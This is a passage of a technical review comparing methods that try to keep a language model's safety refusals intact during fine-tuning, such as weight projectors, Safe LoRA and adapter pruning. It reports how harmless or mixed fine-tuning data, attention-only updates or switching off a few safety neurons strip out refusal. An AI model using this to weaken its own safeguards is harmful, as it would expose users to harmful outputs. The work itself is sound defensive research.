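| Query and key | Residual stream before attention | 4,096 | How much each token attends to the others |
| Value | Residual stream before attention | 4,096 | The content that attention moves between tokens |
| Attention output | Combined results of the attention heads | 4,096 | What attention adds to the residual stream |
| Gate and up-projection | Residual stream after attention | 4,096 | The activations inside the MLP |
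| Down-projection | Activations inside the MLP | 11,008 | What the MLP adds to the residual stream |

An input-side projector depends only on the inputs a matrix receives. The query, key and value matrices receive the same vectors, so they can share one projector. The gate and up-projection matrices can share another for the same reason. The output and down-projection matrices each need their own, which makes four projectors for seven matrices. In Llama-2-7B, these projectors contain about 172 million numbers per layer, 71% of them in the projector for the down-projection.

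The engineer can reduce this storage by keeping only the k protected eigenvectors, as the columns of a matrix U, and using P = I − UUᵀ. With k = 1,000, the down-projection then requires 11 million stored numbers instead of 121 million. Training fewer matrices also reduces storage. Hsu and colleagues put adapters on only the query and value matrices, which share one projector per layer.

### The case for protecting only the down-projection

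Peng and colleagues justify CWAC's choice of the down-projection as a minimal intervention. Everything the MLP computes must pass through this matrix to reach the residual stream, so constraining it controls the MLP's output without restricting the other two MLP matrices. Its input is also wider than the residual stream, which they say makes it easier to separate safety directions from task directions. They acknowledge that the attention output matrix also writes to the residual stream, but argue that it mainly gathers context from other tokens, whereas the MLP's contribution is more directly linked to the content the model generates. Their ablations don't test this reasoning, because they compare the projection constraint with the activation penalty rather than comparing different matrices.

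The first argument leaves out the effect of earlier weights in the same layer. Each activation inside the MLP is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value (leaving aside the nonlinear function on the gate). Suppose a harmful prompt gives a gate value of 1 and an up-projection value of 2. The activation is 2, and a down-projection weight of 1.5 adds 3 along the refusal direction. If fine-tuning lowers the gate value to 0.5 and the up-projection value to 1.6, the activation falls to 0.8 and the down-projection adds only 1.2, even though its own weights have not changed. Peng and colleagues warn about this activation drift, and leaving the gate and up-projection unconstrained allows it to start inside the protected layer.

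The wider input gives the task more directions to use, but some may look free only because Peng and colleagues recorded too few prompts to span all 11,008 dimensions.

Experiments that train only attention are the best test of the third argument because they freeze the MLP completely, which is a stronger constraint than projecting one of its matrices. In the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, training adapters on only the four attention matrices with harmless tasks raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 5.8% to 33.5%. *CSULoRA* reports a larger effect from the same four matrices when 5% of 20,000 training examples were unsafe. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 60.6% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 2.5% to 48.9% on Gemma-3-4B-it.

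All of the task learning in these experiments took place in attention, which may have made the attention updates larger than usual. CWAC trains every matrix, and projecting only the down-projection still removed about two thirds of the harm caused by fine-tuning on harmless data. Constraining only the down-projection is therefore a useful way to constrain fewer matrices, but changes to attention can bypass the constraint.

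### Where localization studies place refusal

Transplants between models seem to support the focus on the MLP. Zong and colleagues copied either all the MLP weights or all the attention weights from a safety-trained model into its partner without safety training. Of 90 harmful prompts, the Qwen-based hybrid refused 63 with the MLP weights and 17 with the attention weights, while the Llama-based hybrid refused 42 and 5, respectively.

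They repeated the test on the Qwen-based pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of the harmful prompts and 33 of the harmless ones, while the attention hybrid refused 8 harmful and 2 harmless prompts. In this model, the MLP weights accounted for much of the refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts.

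The MLP also has far more weights than attention, about seven times as many in the Qwen-based model and about four times as many in Llama-3.1-8B, based on the published dimensions of the two architectures. The Qwen ratio of 61 refusals to 8 is close to seven, so it may largely reflect how much of the model Zong and colleagues copied. The Llama ratio of 42 to 5 is about twice the ratio of weights. This comparison is only a rough check, because refusals need not rise in proportion to the number of copied weights.

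Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained refusal into a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP alone gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning as adapters on the MLP and attention together. They did not test adapters on attention alone, which might have worked just as well.

Their comparison of the three MLP matrices suggests a possible weakness in CWAC, which leaves the up-projection unconstrained. Training only the up-projection did about as well as training the whole MLP, and better on two coding benchmarks, while training only the down-projection did noticeably worse. If training the up-projection is an effective way to add refusal, it may also be an effective way to weaken it.

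Research on safety neurons, which are single rows or columns of weight matrices, points towards attention instead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, report that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat lie in attention and 23% in the MLP. Switching off safety neurons that made up about 0.5% of the model's neurons raised its average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0%. With the safety neurons off, average accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics fell from 36.5% to 34.8%, so the model kept most of its general ability.

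Zhao and colleagues also trained only the safety neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 50 examples of refusals. The attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods, fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. If most of this model's safety neurons are in attention, as they report for the models they studied, training can also strengthen refusal largely through attention.

Several differences in method could explain the disagreement:

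- Zhao and colleagues switched parts off, while Zong and colleagues added parts to a model that lacked them. Suppose attention picks out the harmful part of a request and the MLP turns that signal into a refusal. Damaging attention would then stop the model refusing, but copying attention into a model whose MLP never learned the second step would add little.
- The neuron scores use different units. For an MLP neuron, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the MLP's output changes without it. For attention, they approximate the effect by the change in the attention weights, which are probabilities. Their definition gives a single threshold for both, so the 77% depends partly on how these two scales compare.
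- They keep only neurons that pass the threshold on every harmful prompt. This rule excludes an MLP neuron that responds to weapons but not to fraud, and favours neurons that help to process almost any text.

None of the three studies compared how well refusal survived fine-tuning when projectors were put on different matrices of the same model. Without that test, the cautious choice, as with layers, is to either project or freeze every matrix.

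### Safe LoRA's test for each matrix

Some methods wait until training is over and then decide how much of each matrix's update to keep. In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues start from the weight difference V = W_aligned − W_unaligned for each matrix that has an adapter. The faster version of their method then forms

M = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F.

(They call this matrix C, which here stands for the activation covariance.) M multiplies the update from the left, so it acts on the matrix's outputs. To decide whether to apply it, they compute the cosine similarity between the update and its corrected version,

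⟨ΔW, MΔW⟩_F / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖MΔW‖_F),

where ⟨·,·⟩_F multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the cosine is at most a threshold τ, MΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it is. The engineer can also fix the number of replacements and choose the updates with the lowest cosines. Hsu and colleagues found that a good balance needed corrections in about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

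M is not a true projector. Projecting a vector twice gives the same result as projecting it once, so a projector P satisfies P² = P and all its eigenvalues are 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of M are σᵢ²/‖V‖_F, where the σᵢ are the singular values of V, and these can be any non-negative numbers.

For example, let V be a 2 by 2 matrix with 0.4 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖_F = 0.5, and M has 0.32 and 0.18 on its diagonal. M² has 0.1024 and 0.0324, so M is not a projector. V spans the whole plane, so a true projector onto its columns would leave every update unchanged, but M shrinks the one-column update (1, 1) to (0.32, 0.18), which is 26% of the original length. If V were ten times larger, M would have 3.2 and 1.8 on its diagonal and would make the same update 2.6 times as long. The cosine between the original and corrected updates is 0.96 in both cases, so the threshold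 test cannot distinguish a correction that shrinks an update from one that enlarges it.

The rescaling may account for much of the method's effect. The eigenvalues of M add up to ‖V‖_F, so for a matrix with 4,096 outputs their average is ‖V‖_F/4,096. If ‖V‖_F were 10, the average would be about 0.002, and replacing an update would nearly delete it in most directions. Consistent with this, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that setting τ to 1, which replaces every update, returned Mistral's attack success rate almost to its original level. An engineer should therefore compare ‖MΔW‖_F with ‖ΔW‖_F for each replaced update before relying on Safe LoRA.

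### CSULoRA's gradual shrinkage

*CSULoRA* uses the same V but builds true projectors from it, one for each side of the matrix. P_L projects onto the main output directions of V and P_R onto its main input directions, with enough directions to keep 95% of V's energy. Together they split a trained update into four blocks:

- P_L ΔW P_R, which fits the alignment directions on both sides
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), which fits only on the output side
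- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, which fits only on the input side
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), which fits on neither side.

The method keeps the first block whole. For each of the other blocks, ΔW_b, it chooses the replacement X that minimises

½‖X − ΔW_b‖_F² + ½λ_b‖X‖_F².

Setting the gradient to zero gives X − ΔW_b + λ_bX = 0, so X = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b). The penalty λ_b is the block's energy E_b divided by a reference value. This reference value is the energy of the first block plus 5% of the update's total energy. The table shows the values for an update with a total energy of 10 and a first-block energy of 4, so the reference value is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

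| Block fits the alignment directions on | Energy | λ | Share of the block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | none | 100% |
| Output side only | 3 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Input side only | 2 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Neither side | 1 | 0.22 | 82% |

The method shrinks a block according to how large it is, not how badly it fits. Here the block that fits on neither side is the smallest of the three, so the method keeps the largest fraction of it. If that block held all the energy, λ would be 20 and the method would keep about 5% of it.

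The corrected update can have up to twice the adapter's rank, so the last step replaces it with the closest matrix of the original rank. The procedure needs no further training and has no threshold to tune.

### Removing whole adapters

Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the adapters that fit the alignment directions worst and leave the others untouched. For each adapter they measure the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖_F, where P is a projector built from V, and convert it into a score,

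(s_max − s_min)/IQR × (d − mean of d).

IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances, and s_max and s_min are the limits of their range. Of these quantities, only d differs between the model's adapters, so ranking the adapters by score gives the same order as ranking them by d.

This ranking accounts for the size of the update, which Safe LoRA's cosine does not. An update of length 10 whose component outside the subspace has length 2 gets a distance of 2. An update of length 1 that lies entirely outside the subspace gets a distance of 1, so the larger update ranks first. This is reasonable if large updates do more damage, but it may also remove the changes most important to the task.

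The published formula for P is Safe LoRA's exact projector. This equals the identity when V is invertible, so every distance would be zero. Ao and colleagues also tested replacing the selected updates with PΔW instead of deleting them, which lowered the attack success rate from 25.3% to 6.7%. The identity would have changed nothing, so their code must use an approximation that is not in the published formula.

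The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, with adapters on the four attention matrices. Removing ten adapters cut the attack success rate from 25.3% to 6.9% and hardly changed the summary score. Removing five gave 7.9%, 15 gave 7.6% and 20 gave 8.6%. Removing every adapter restores the original model, which had a rate of 5.2%. The rate didn't fall steadily as more adapters were removed, although differences this small could be noise.

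*CSULoRA* compares all three methods on its mixture of 19,000 harmless and 1,000 unsafe examples. The first score for each model is its average accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
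| LoRA, no correction | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusal on both models while keeping 60% of the instruction-following gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. With the same threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama, so a threshold that works on one model may not work on another.

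Safe Pruning LoRA did far worse in this comparison than in its own paper, although it removed ten adapters in both. Training here processed about 60,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 5,500 in the test by Ao and colleagues. The longer training may have spread the damage over more matrices. If so, larger fine-tuning jobs require removing more adapters.

The comparison probably favors CSULoRA somewhat, because the competing methods ran at default or recommended settings. The safety measure looks for refusal phrases, including statements that something is dangerous or illegal, so it can count as a refusal an answer that gives a warning and then complies. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, multiplying the whole adapter by a constant below 1, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from treating directions differently and how much from making the update smaller.

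### One energy share or one rank for all matrices

An input-side projector also has to suit each matrix, because the eigenvalues of C can fall quickly for one matrix and slowly for another. Suppose a query matrix and a down-projection each have eight inputs and a total energy of 1,000, with these invented eigenvalues:

- Query: 900, 60, 20, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1
- Down-projection: 350, 250, 150, 100, 70, 40, 25, 15

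For the query matrix, the first two eigenvalues add up to 960, so a 95% energy share protects two directions. For the down-projection, the first five add up to 920 and the first six to 960, so the same share protects six directions. The table compares this with a fixed rank of four for both matrices, which also protects eight directions in total.

| Rule | Matrix | Protected rank k | Free directions | Unprotected energy |
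|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% energy share | Query | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 95% energy share | Down-projection | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Fixed rank | Query | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Fixed rank | Down-projection | 4 | 4 | 150 |

The fixed rank leaves twice as much energy unprotected as the energy share does, 160 compared with 80, and nearly all of it is in the down-projection. With the fixed rank, the worst-case change in that matrix's outputs is 39% of what it would be without a constraint, compared with 20% under the energy share. The fixed rank also leaves two fewer directions for the new task in the query matrix, while adding little protection there. Its advantage is that it leaves four directions for the new task in the down-projection instead of two.

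An equal energy share does not guarantee equal leakage, because training may change some matrices more than others. If the spectral norm s of the update is 0.1 for the query matrix and 0.2 for the down-projection, the bounds on the squared change are 0.1² × 40 = 0.4 and 0.2² × 40 = 1.6. An engineer can correct for this by measuring s for each matrix in a short trial run and raising k where s is large.

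The query, key and value matrices share one C, so a given energy share yields the same k for all three. If the value matrix receives much larger updates than the other two, the engineer can protect more directions in that matrix using the same set of eigenvectors, without recording new activations.

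## What the constraint costs in task accuracy

A constraint rarely leaves an adapter too few directions to learn in. Even with 3,500 of a matrix's 4,096 input directions protected, 596 remain, far more than a rank-8 adapter can use. The constraint limits learning to the extent that the task's activations lie in the protected directions.

### The available share

Let the columns of X_task be a matrix's inputs on the training examples, and let C_task = X_task X_taskᵀ. The available share is

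trace(P C_task) / trace(C_task),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The denominator is the total energy of the task inputs, and the numerator is the energy left after projection. In the three-input example used earlier to introduce the projector, the task inputs were (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with a total energy of 11 + 2 = 13. With k = 1, projection turns them into (1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which have an energy of 3, so the available share is 3/13, or 23%. With k = 2 it is 2/13, or 15%.

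Two tasks can have very different shares under the same projector. Take the invented spectrum from the discussion of cutoffs, with harmful-prompt eigenvalues of 640, 200, 80, 40, 20, 12, 6 and 2. Suppose two tasks have these energies along the same eight directions:

- Task A: 500, 250, 100, 60, 40, 25, 15, 10
- Task B: 250, 150, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100

| Energy share protected | Protected rank k | Free directions | Available share, task A | Available share, task B |
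|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 15% | 50% |
| 95% | 4 | 4 | 9% | 40% |
| 99% | 6 | 2 | 2.5% | 20% |

The share also indicates how much the constraint slows training. The plain gradient step, −ηG X_taskᵀ, where G holds the output gradients, lowers the loss by about η‖G X_taskᵀ‖_F². The projected step lowers it by about η‖G X_taskᵀP‖_F². If the entries of G were random and unrelated to the inputs, the expected decrease from the projected step would be the available share times the decrease from the plain step. Real gradients are not random, so it is better to compute the ratio of the two squared norms directly, which takes one backward pass over a batch of task data.

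Training can make up for a low share with a larger update, but that weakens the protection. Suppose training on task A with k = 4 enlarges the update in the free directions until the task's outputs change as much as they would without the constraint. The squared size of the update in those directions must grow by a factor of 1/0.09, or about 11, and the squared leak on harmful prompts grows with it. The projector leaves 4% of the harmful energy unprotected, so the squared leak ends up at 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of its unconstrained value. For task B it would be 10%.

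The available share can be misleading when all task inputs have a component in common. Suppose positive film reviews reach a matrix as (10, 1) and negative ones as (10, −1), and the constraint protects the first direction. The available share is only 1%, but the two classes differ only in the free direction. If the inputs were (1, 10) and (−1, 10), the share would be 99%, but the matrix could not learn to separate them. Subtracting the mean task input before computing C_task corrects the shares to 100% and 0%.

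Zhang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues do not report an available share for their projectors. The closest measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, whose method, WSR-Tune, writes each weight matrix in the coordinates of C's eigenvectors and freezes the 10% of coefficients that most affect the loss on refusal examples. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with examples they had not used to build the constraint. The frozen coefficients covered 53.0% of the activation energy of safety examples and 35.9% of that of GSM8K problems, which leaves 64.1% available to the task. Freezing 10% of the original weights by the same criterion covered 32.1% and 28.7%, so the change of coordinates made the protection more selective. (WSR-Tune can protect different directions for each output of a matrix, so these figures are averages and do not describe a single projector P.)

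A projector that protects 95% of the harmful energy would probably leave the task much less than 64% of its energy, because covering more harmful energy eventually means covering more task energy too. The trade-off also depends on the module, with the ratio of covered safety energy to covered mathematics energy ranging from 1.36 for the query and key matrices to 1.83 for the up-projection.

### Freezing from 1% to 50% of the coefficients

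Kim and colleagues also varied the proportion of coefficients that WSR-Tune freezes. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods.

| Coefficients frozen | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary full fine-tuning) | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 38.4% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 40.4% |
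| 50% | 5.1% | 37.8% |

Freezing lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and freezing 50% of the coefficients instead of 1% lowered it by only one more point. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Most of the differences between the frozen runs could therefore be noise.

Surprisingly, freezing 1% gave nearly the full safety benefit. Refusal may depend mostly on the few most sensitive coefficients. Alternatively, much of the effect may come from the change of coordinates, because the AdamW optimizer rescales each coordinate separately and so takes a different path in the new ones. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish the two explanations, but the sweep starts at 1%. Without that run, the flat accuracy figures are weak evidence that a large protected rank has little effect on task accuracy.

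### GuardSpace's accuracy

GuardSpace usually matched or beat ordinary LoRA in task accuracy, even though it projects every matrix it trains. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K, training on 1,000 examples at a time, 900 from the task and 100 harmful.

| Model and task | Accuracy: original | LoRA | GuardSpace | Harmful score: LoRA | GuardSpace |
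|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 28.9% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 64.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 13.8% | 23.8% | 28.0% | 56.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 49.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% | 30.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 77.2% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |

Across the three Llama-2 tasks, GuardSpace averaged 69.75% accuracy and a harmful score of 2.40%, compared with 67.53% and 40.53% for LoRA. The original Llama-2 also had a harmful score of 2.40%, so GuardSpace lost no safety on this measure.

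The accuracy comparison is less fair than the safety comparison. GuardSpace's adapters have a rank of 128, while the LoRA baseline has rank 8 and covers only the query and value matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, GuardSpace trains about 1.05 million parameters and the baseline trains 65,536. GuardSpace's accuracy advantage may come from this extra capacity. Raising its rank from 128 to 512 left accuracy about the same, but that doesn't show how much accuracy would change between ranks 8 and 128.

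GuardSpace has two components, the projector and an unusual starting point for the adapters. An ablation on Llama-2 and GSM8K separates them.

| Adapters start from | Projector | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in ordinary LoRA | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Smallest components of WC | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Smallest components of WC | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

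The projector accounts for almost all of the safety, and the starting point accounts for most of the accuracy. The last two rows differ only in the projector, so they give the best estimate of how much it lowers accuracy, which is 0.6 points. The GSM8K scores in these rows are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 problems. A gap of 0.6 points would then be three problems, well within the noise.

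The same caution applies to GuardSpace's 4.2-point lead over LoRA on this task, which shrinks to 1.4 points when averaged over five different shares of harmful data. Some of the lead may also come from comparing runs made by different groups. Zhang and colleagues follow the setup of *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method that penalizes the part of an update outside the alignment direction. For AG News, the two papers report identical accuracies and harmful scores for all seven baselines, to the second decimal. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied those results instead of repeating the runs. Small differences in software or the choice of test examples could then account for about a point of GuardSpace's advantage on AG News.

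### CWAC's projection and the cost of freezing

CWAC projects only one matrix per layer, yet its reported loss of accuracy on mathematics is much larger. Peng and colleagues' ablation compares projection without the activation penalty, freezing with SPPFT, and ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Projection only: SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | Freezing: SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
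|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.2 | −2.2 | −7.0 | −0.7 | −6.1 | −11.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +1.1 | −2.6 | −8.8 | −0.6 | −6.6 | −12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.9 | −0.9 | −6.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.8 | −1.3 | −7.0 | −0.5 | −5.1 | −11.9 |

Freezing reduced task accuracy more than projection did in all twelve comparisons, as one would expect. It also left harmful scores higher, so on these figures projection is the better choice for both accuracy and safety.

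The full method, which adds the activation penalty, recovered the lost accuracy. It scored 0.5 to 2 points above ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, and 7 to 10 points above projection alone. This is hard to explain, because a penalty does not give training any new way to fit the task. The penalty might help the model generalise, or the runs might differ in some other setting.

The exact figures may not be reliable, because the baselines change from one table to another in the same paper. In the ablation, SPPFT solves 57.1% of GSM8K problems on Llama-2, but in the main results it solves 38.3%. Freezing therefore lowers accuracy by 11 points in one table and 32 in the other. For Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning scores 75.1% in one table and 87.6% in the other. The average harmful score for Llama-2 is also inconsistent, as mentioned earlier.

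The individual scores are also odd. Peng and colleagues describe test sets of 1,000 examples, which allow accuracies only in steps of 0.1 points, yet the tables contain values such as 92.58%. Averaging over several runs could produce such values, though they do not mention averaging. It would not explain why 43 of the 144 individual scores in the ablation end in .12, when chance would give one or two. The order of the methods may still be right, but the table is not reliable enough for an engineer to plan around a loss of "6 to 9 points" until another group has repeated the experiment.

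If these accuracy losses are roughly right, the gap between GuardSpace's 0.6 points and CWAC's 6 to 9 may reflect how much each model had to learn. Training on GuardSpace's 900 mathematics examples raised Llama-2's accuracy from 13.8% to 28.0%, a modest change that may have needed few of the protected directions. CWAC trains the whole model on 5,000 examples, which changes it far more and gives the constraint more to block.

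### Why reasoning tasks may lose more

Other methods also tend to lose more accuracy on GSM8K than on news classification, as did nine of the eleven that Kim and colleagues tested on both tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows six of the eleven. Lisa alternates between safety training and task training, with a penalty if the weights drift too far between the two, and WSR-LoRA is the adapter version of WSR-Tune. Changes are percentage-point differences from an unconstrained run of the same type.

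| Method | Compared with | GSM8K | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSR-Tune | Full fine-tuning | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| WSR-LoRA | LoRA | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| AsFT | LoRA | −16.5 | −1.3 |
| Lisa | LoRA | −21.8 | −2.0 |
| SaLoRA | LoRA | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Safe LoRA | LoRA | −5.1 | −9.6 |

This is probably partly because classification requires less new learning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 28.9% on SST-2 before fine-tuning, although guessing between two labels gives about 50%. It evidently failed to answer in the expected form, since a chat model of this size can usually tell praise from criticism. Teaching a model to output one of two labels may take only a few directions, and if the constraint blocks some of them, fine-tuning can use others.

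A mathematics problem also requires several correct steps in a row, so small losses in per-step accuracy compound. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 33% of problems. At 77% per step it solves 27%, a drop of about six points, compared with three points on a single-step task.

Mathematics may also share more activity with harmful prompts than classification does. Ponkshe and colleagues found overlap between mathematics and harmful prompts, which is compatible with this, but they did not include classification prompts for comparison. Computing the available share for GSM8K and AG News under the same projector would test for a difference directly. The result would still need to be checked against measured accuracy, because the same researchers found that directions holding equal shares of an update's energy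 can affect behaviour unequally.

Safe LoRA is the clearest exception in the table. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-2, where it lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on SST-2 and 3.1 on AG News, but by 0.2 on GSM8K. Unlike most of the other methods, Safe LoRA changes the update after training. When a constraint applies during training, the model can use the remaining directions to learn what it would have learned in the blocked ones, but a later correction can remove the part of the update that produces the right label, with no further training to replace it. The pattern does not hold for every model, since Safe LoRA lowered GSM8K accuracy by 16 points on Qwen-2-7B.

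### When a constrained model beats plain fine-tuning

A constraint can only remove options from training, so when it raises test accuracy, a plausible explanation is that it reduces overfitting. Yang and colleagues train for ten passes through 1,000 examples, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise them, and limiting the update can prevent some of that. Gemma-2-9B-IT is an extreme case, because fine-tuning it on GSM8K with LoRA lowered its accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%. A method could therefore score well simply by undoing the training, and Safe LoRA reached 77.0%, almost the original score. GuardSpace scored 70.2%, slightly above LoRA, but the original model was both more accurate and safer, with a harmful score of 2.0% against GuardSpace's 2.8%, so fine-tuning that model on that dataset was not worthwhile.

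A constrained method sometimes outscores ordinary fine-tuning because the ordinary run went badly. WSR-Tune beat full fine-tuning on five of the six chat models in Kim and colleagues' main comparisons. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, where WSR-Tune scored 13.7% and full fine-tuning 12.1%. But ordinary LoRA scored 25.3% with the same model and task, so full fine-tuning had gone badly, and a small gain over it is little evidence of the constraint's effect. The adapter version of WSR-Tune scored 1.3 points lower than LoRA. Peng and colleagues report a larger gain for Mistral-7B on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, where CWAC scored 90.7% and ordinary fine-tuning 64.5%. Their other three models scored above 93% with ordinary fine-tuning, so Mistral's low score probably reflects a failed or unstable run.

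When the training data contains harmful examples, a projector may also improve task accuracy by keeping them from influencing the update. Their inputs lie largely in the protected directions, so the changes training can still make mostly serve the task. This cannot fully explain GuardSpace's lead over LoRA on GSM8K, because GuardSpace also led by 1.4 points when the data was entirely harmless.

### Comparing accuracies across papers

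Three groups applied AsFT to Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, and their results show how much the measured cost depends on the setup.

| Source | Unconstrained training | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with AsFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LoRA, rank 8, 10% harmful data | 23.8% | 26.0% | +2.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | LoRA, rank 16 | 36.2% | 19.7% | −16.5 |
| Peng and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 70.8% | 57.4% | −13.5 |

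AsFT appears to cause no loss of task accuracy in one experiment and a very large loss in the other two. Kim and colleagues used the same penalty weight as Zhang and colleagues, 1, but a learning rate six times as high and three epochs instead of ten. A fixed penalty can affect a fast, short run quite differently from a slow, long one. Kim and colleagues also put five worked examples in each test prompt, which can change a model's score without changing its weights.

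The accuracies without a constraint are also hard to compare. Full fine-tuning of the same model for three epochs gave 41.2% for Kim and colleagues and 70.8% for Peng and colleagues. This gap of nearly 30 points is larger than almost any accuracy loss attributed to a constraint. Comparing GuardSpace's 28.0% with CWAC's 72.6% therefore doesn't show which projector limits task learning less.

The fairest way to measure the accuracy lost to a constraint is to compare constrained and unconstrained runs with the same data, modules, adapter rank and training schedule. The original model's score is also useful, because the loss can then be compared with the gain from fine-tuning. On Qwen-2-7B, LoRA raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.4 points. GuardSpace kept 94% of that gain, AsFT 83% and Safe LoRA 8%, although their accuracies were all within 15 points of each other.

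## What the constraint does to refusals of harmless requests

Task accuracy does not show how a fine-tuned model treats harmless requests outside its task. A model can solve mathematics problems well and still refuse to explain how to kill the lights, because the word "kill" also appears in harmful requests. A constraint that preserves a model's behaviour on harmful prompts should, in theory, also preserve many of these mistaken refusals, because similar prompts produce similar activations. Few researchers have measured this, and the best data come from Safe LoRA, which is not an exact projector.

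### Why a projector preserves mistaken refusals

Suppose a harmless prompt gives a projected matrix the input activation y. Fine-tuning then changes the matrix's output by ΔWPy. If y lies almost entirely in the protected directions, this change is close to zero, just as it is for the recorded harmful prompts. When every trained matrix has such a projector, the model keeps responding to that prompt as it did before fine-tuning, even if it wrongly refused it.

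In an invented example, a matrix has two inputs, one for alarming wording and one for signs of a harmless purpose. It computes a refusal score with weights (1, −1), and the model refuses if the score is above 1. A harmful prompt with inputs (2, 0) scores 2. A harmless prompt with equally alarming wording has inputs (2, 0.5) and scores 1.5, so the original model wrongly refuses it. Fine-tuning on harmless data would add (−0.8, −0.6) to the weights. A constraint that protects the first input direction reduces this update to (0, −0.6).

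| Model | Harmful prompt | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, refuses | 1.5, refuses |
| Fine-tuned, no constraint | 0.4, answers | −0.4, answers |
| Fine-tuned, constraint | 2.0, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| Fine-tuned, constraint, free part of the update doubled | 2.0, refuses | 0.9, answers |

Without a constraint, fine-tuning removes both the correct refusal of the harmful prompt and the mistaken refusal of the harmless one. With the constraint, both refusals survive at first, but a larger update in the free direction removes the mistaken one without affecting the harmful prompt. So a constrained model can still learn to answer harmless look-alikes if the training data push it toward doing so and the constraint does not protect the direction that separates them from harmful prompts. Raising the protected rank k to 2 would also protect that direction and make the mistaken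 refusal permanent.

An engineer can estimate before fine-tuning how strongly a projector will preserve mistaken refusals. If the columns of Y are a matrix's inputs on harmless look-alikes, ‖PY‖_F² / ‖Y‖_F² is the share of their energy that lies in free directions. In the example it is 0.25/4.25, or 6%. If the share is low in every matrix, the fine-tuned model will probably refuse about as many look-alikes as the original did. Zhang and colleagues built one version of GuardSpace's projector from OR-Bench, a collection that contains both toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes. A projector built from OR-Bench should use only the toxic prompts, because including the look-alikes would directly preserve the model's existing treatment of them.

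An exact projector does not make the model more likely to refuse the prompts it covers, but methods that correct an update after training can do so. Suppose one part of an update lowers a prompt's refusal score by 3 and another part raises it by 2. The fine-tuned model's score is then 1 point below the original model's, but a correction that deletes only the first part leaves it 2 points above. Rescaling can also increase refusals. The matrix that Safe LoRA applies to an update can enlarge it along the directions that alignment training changed most, and some of those directions may promote refusal of any request.

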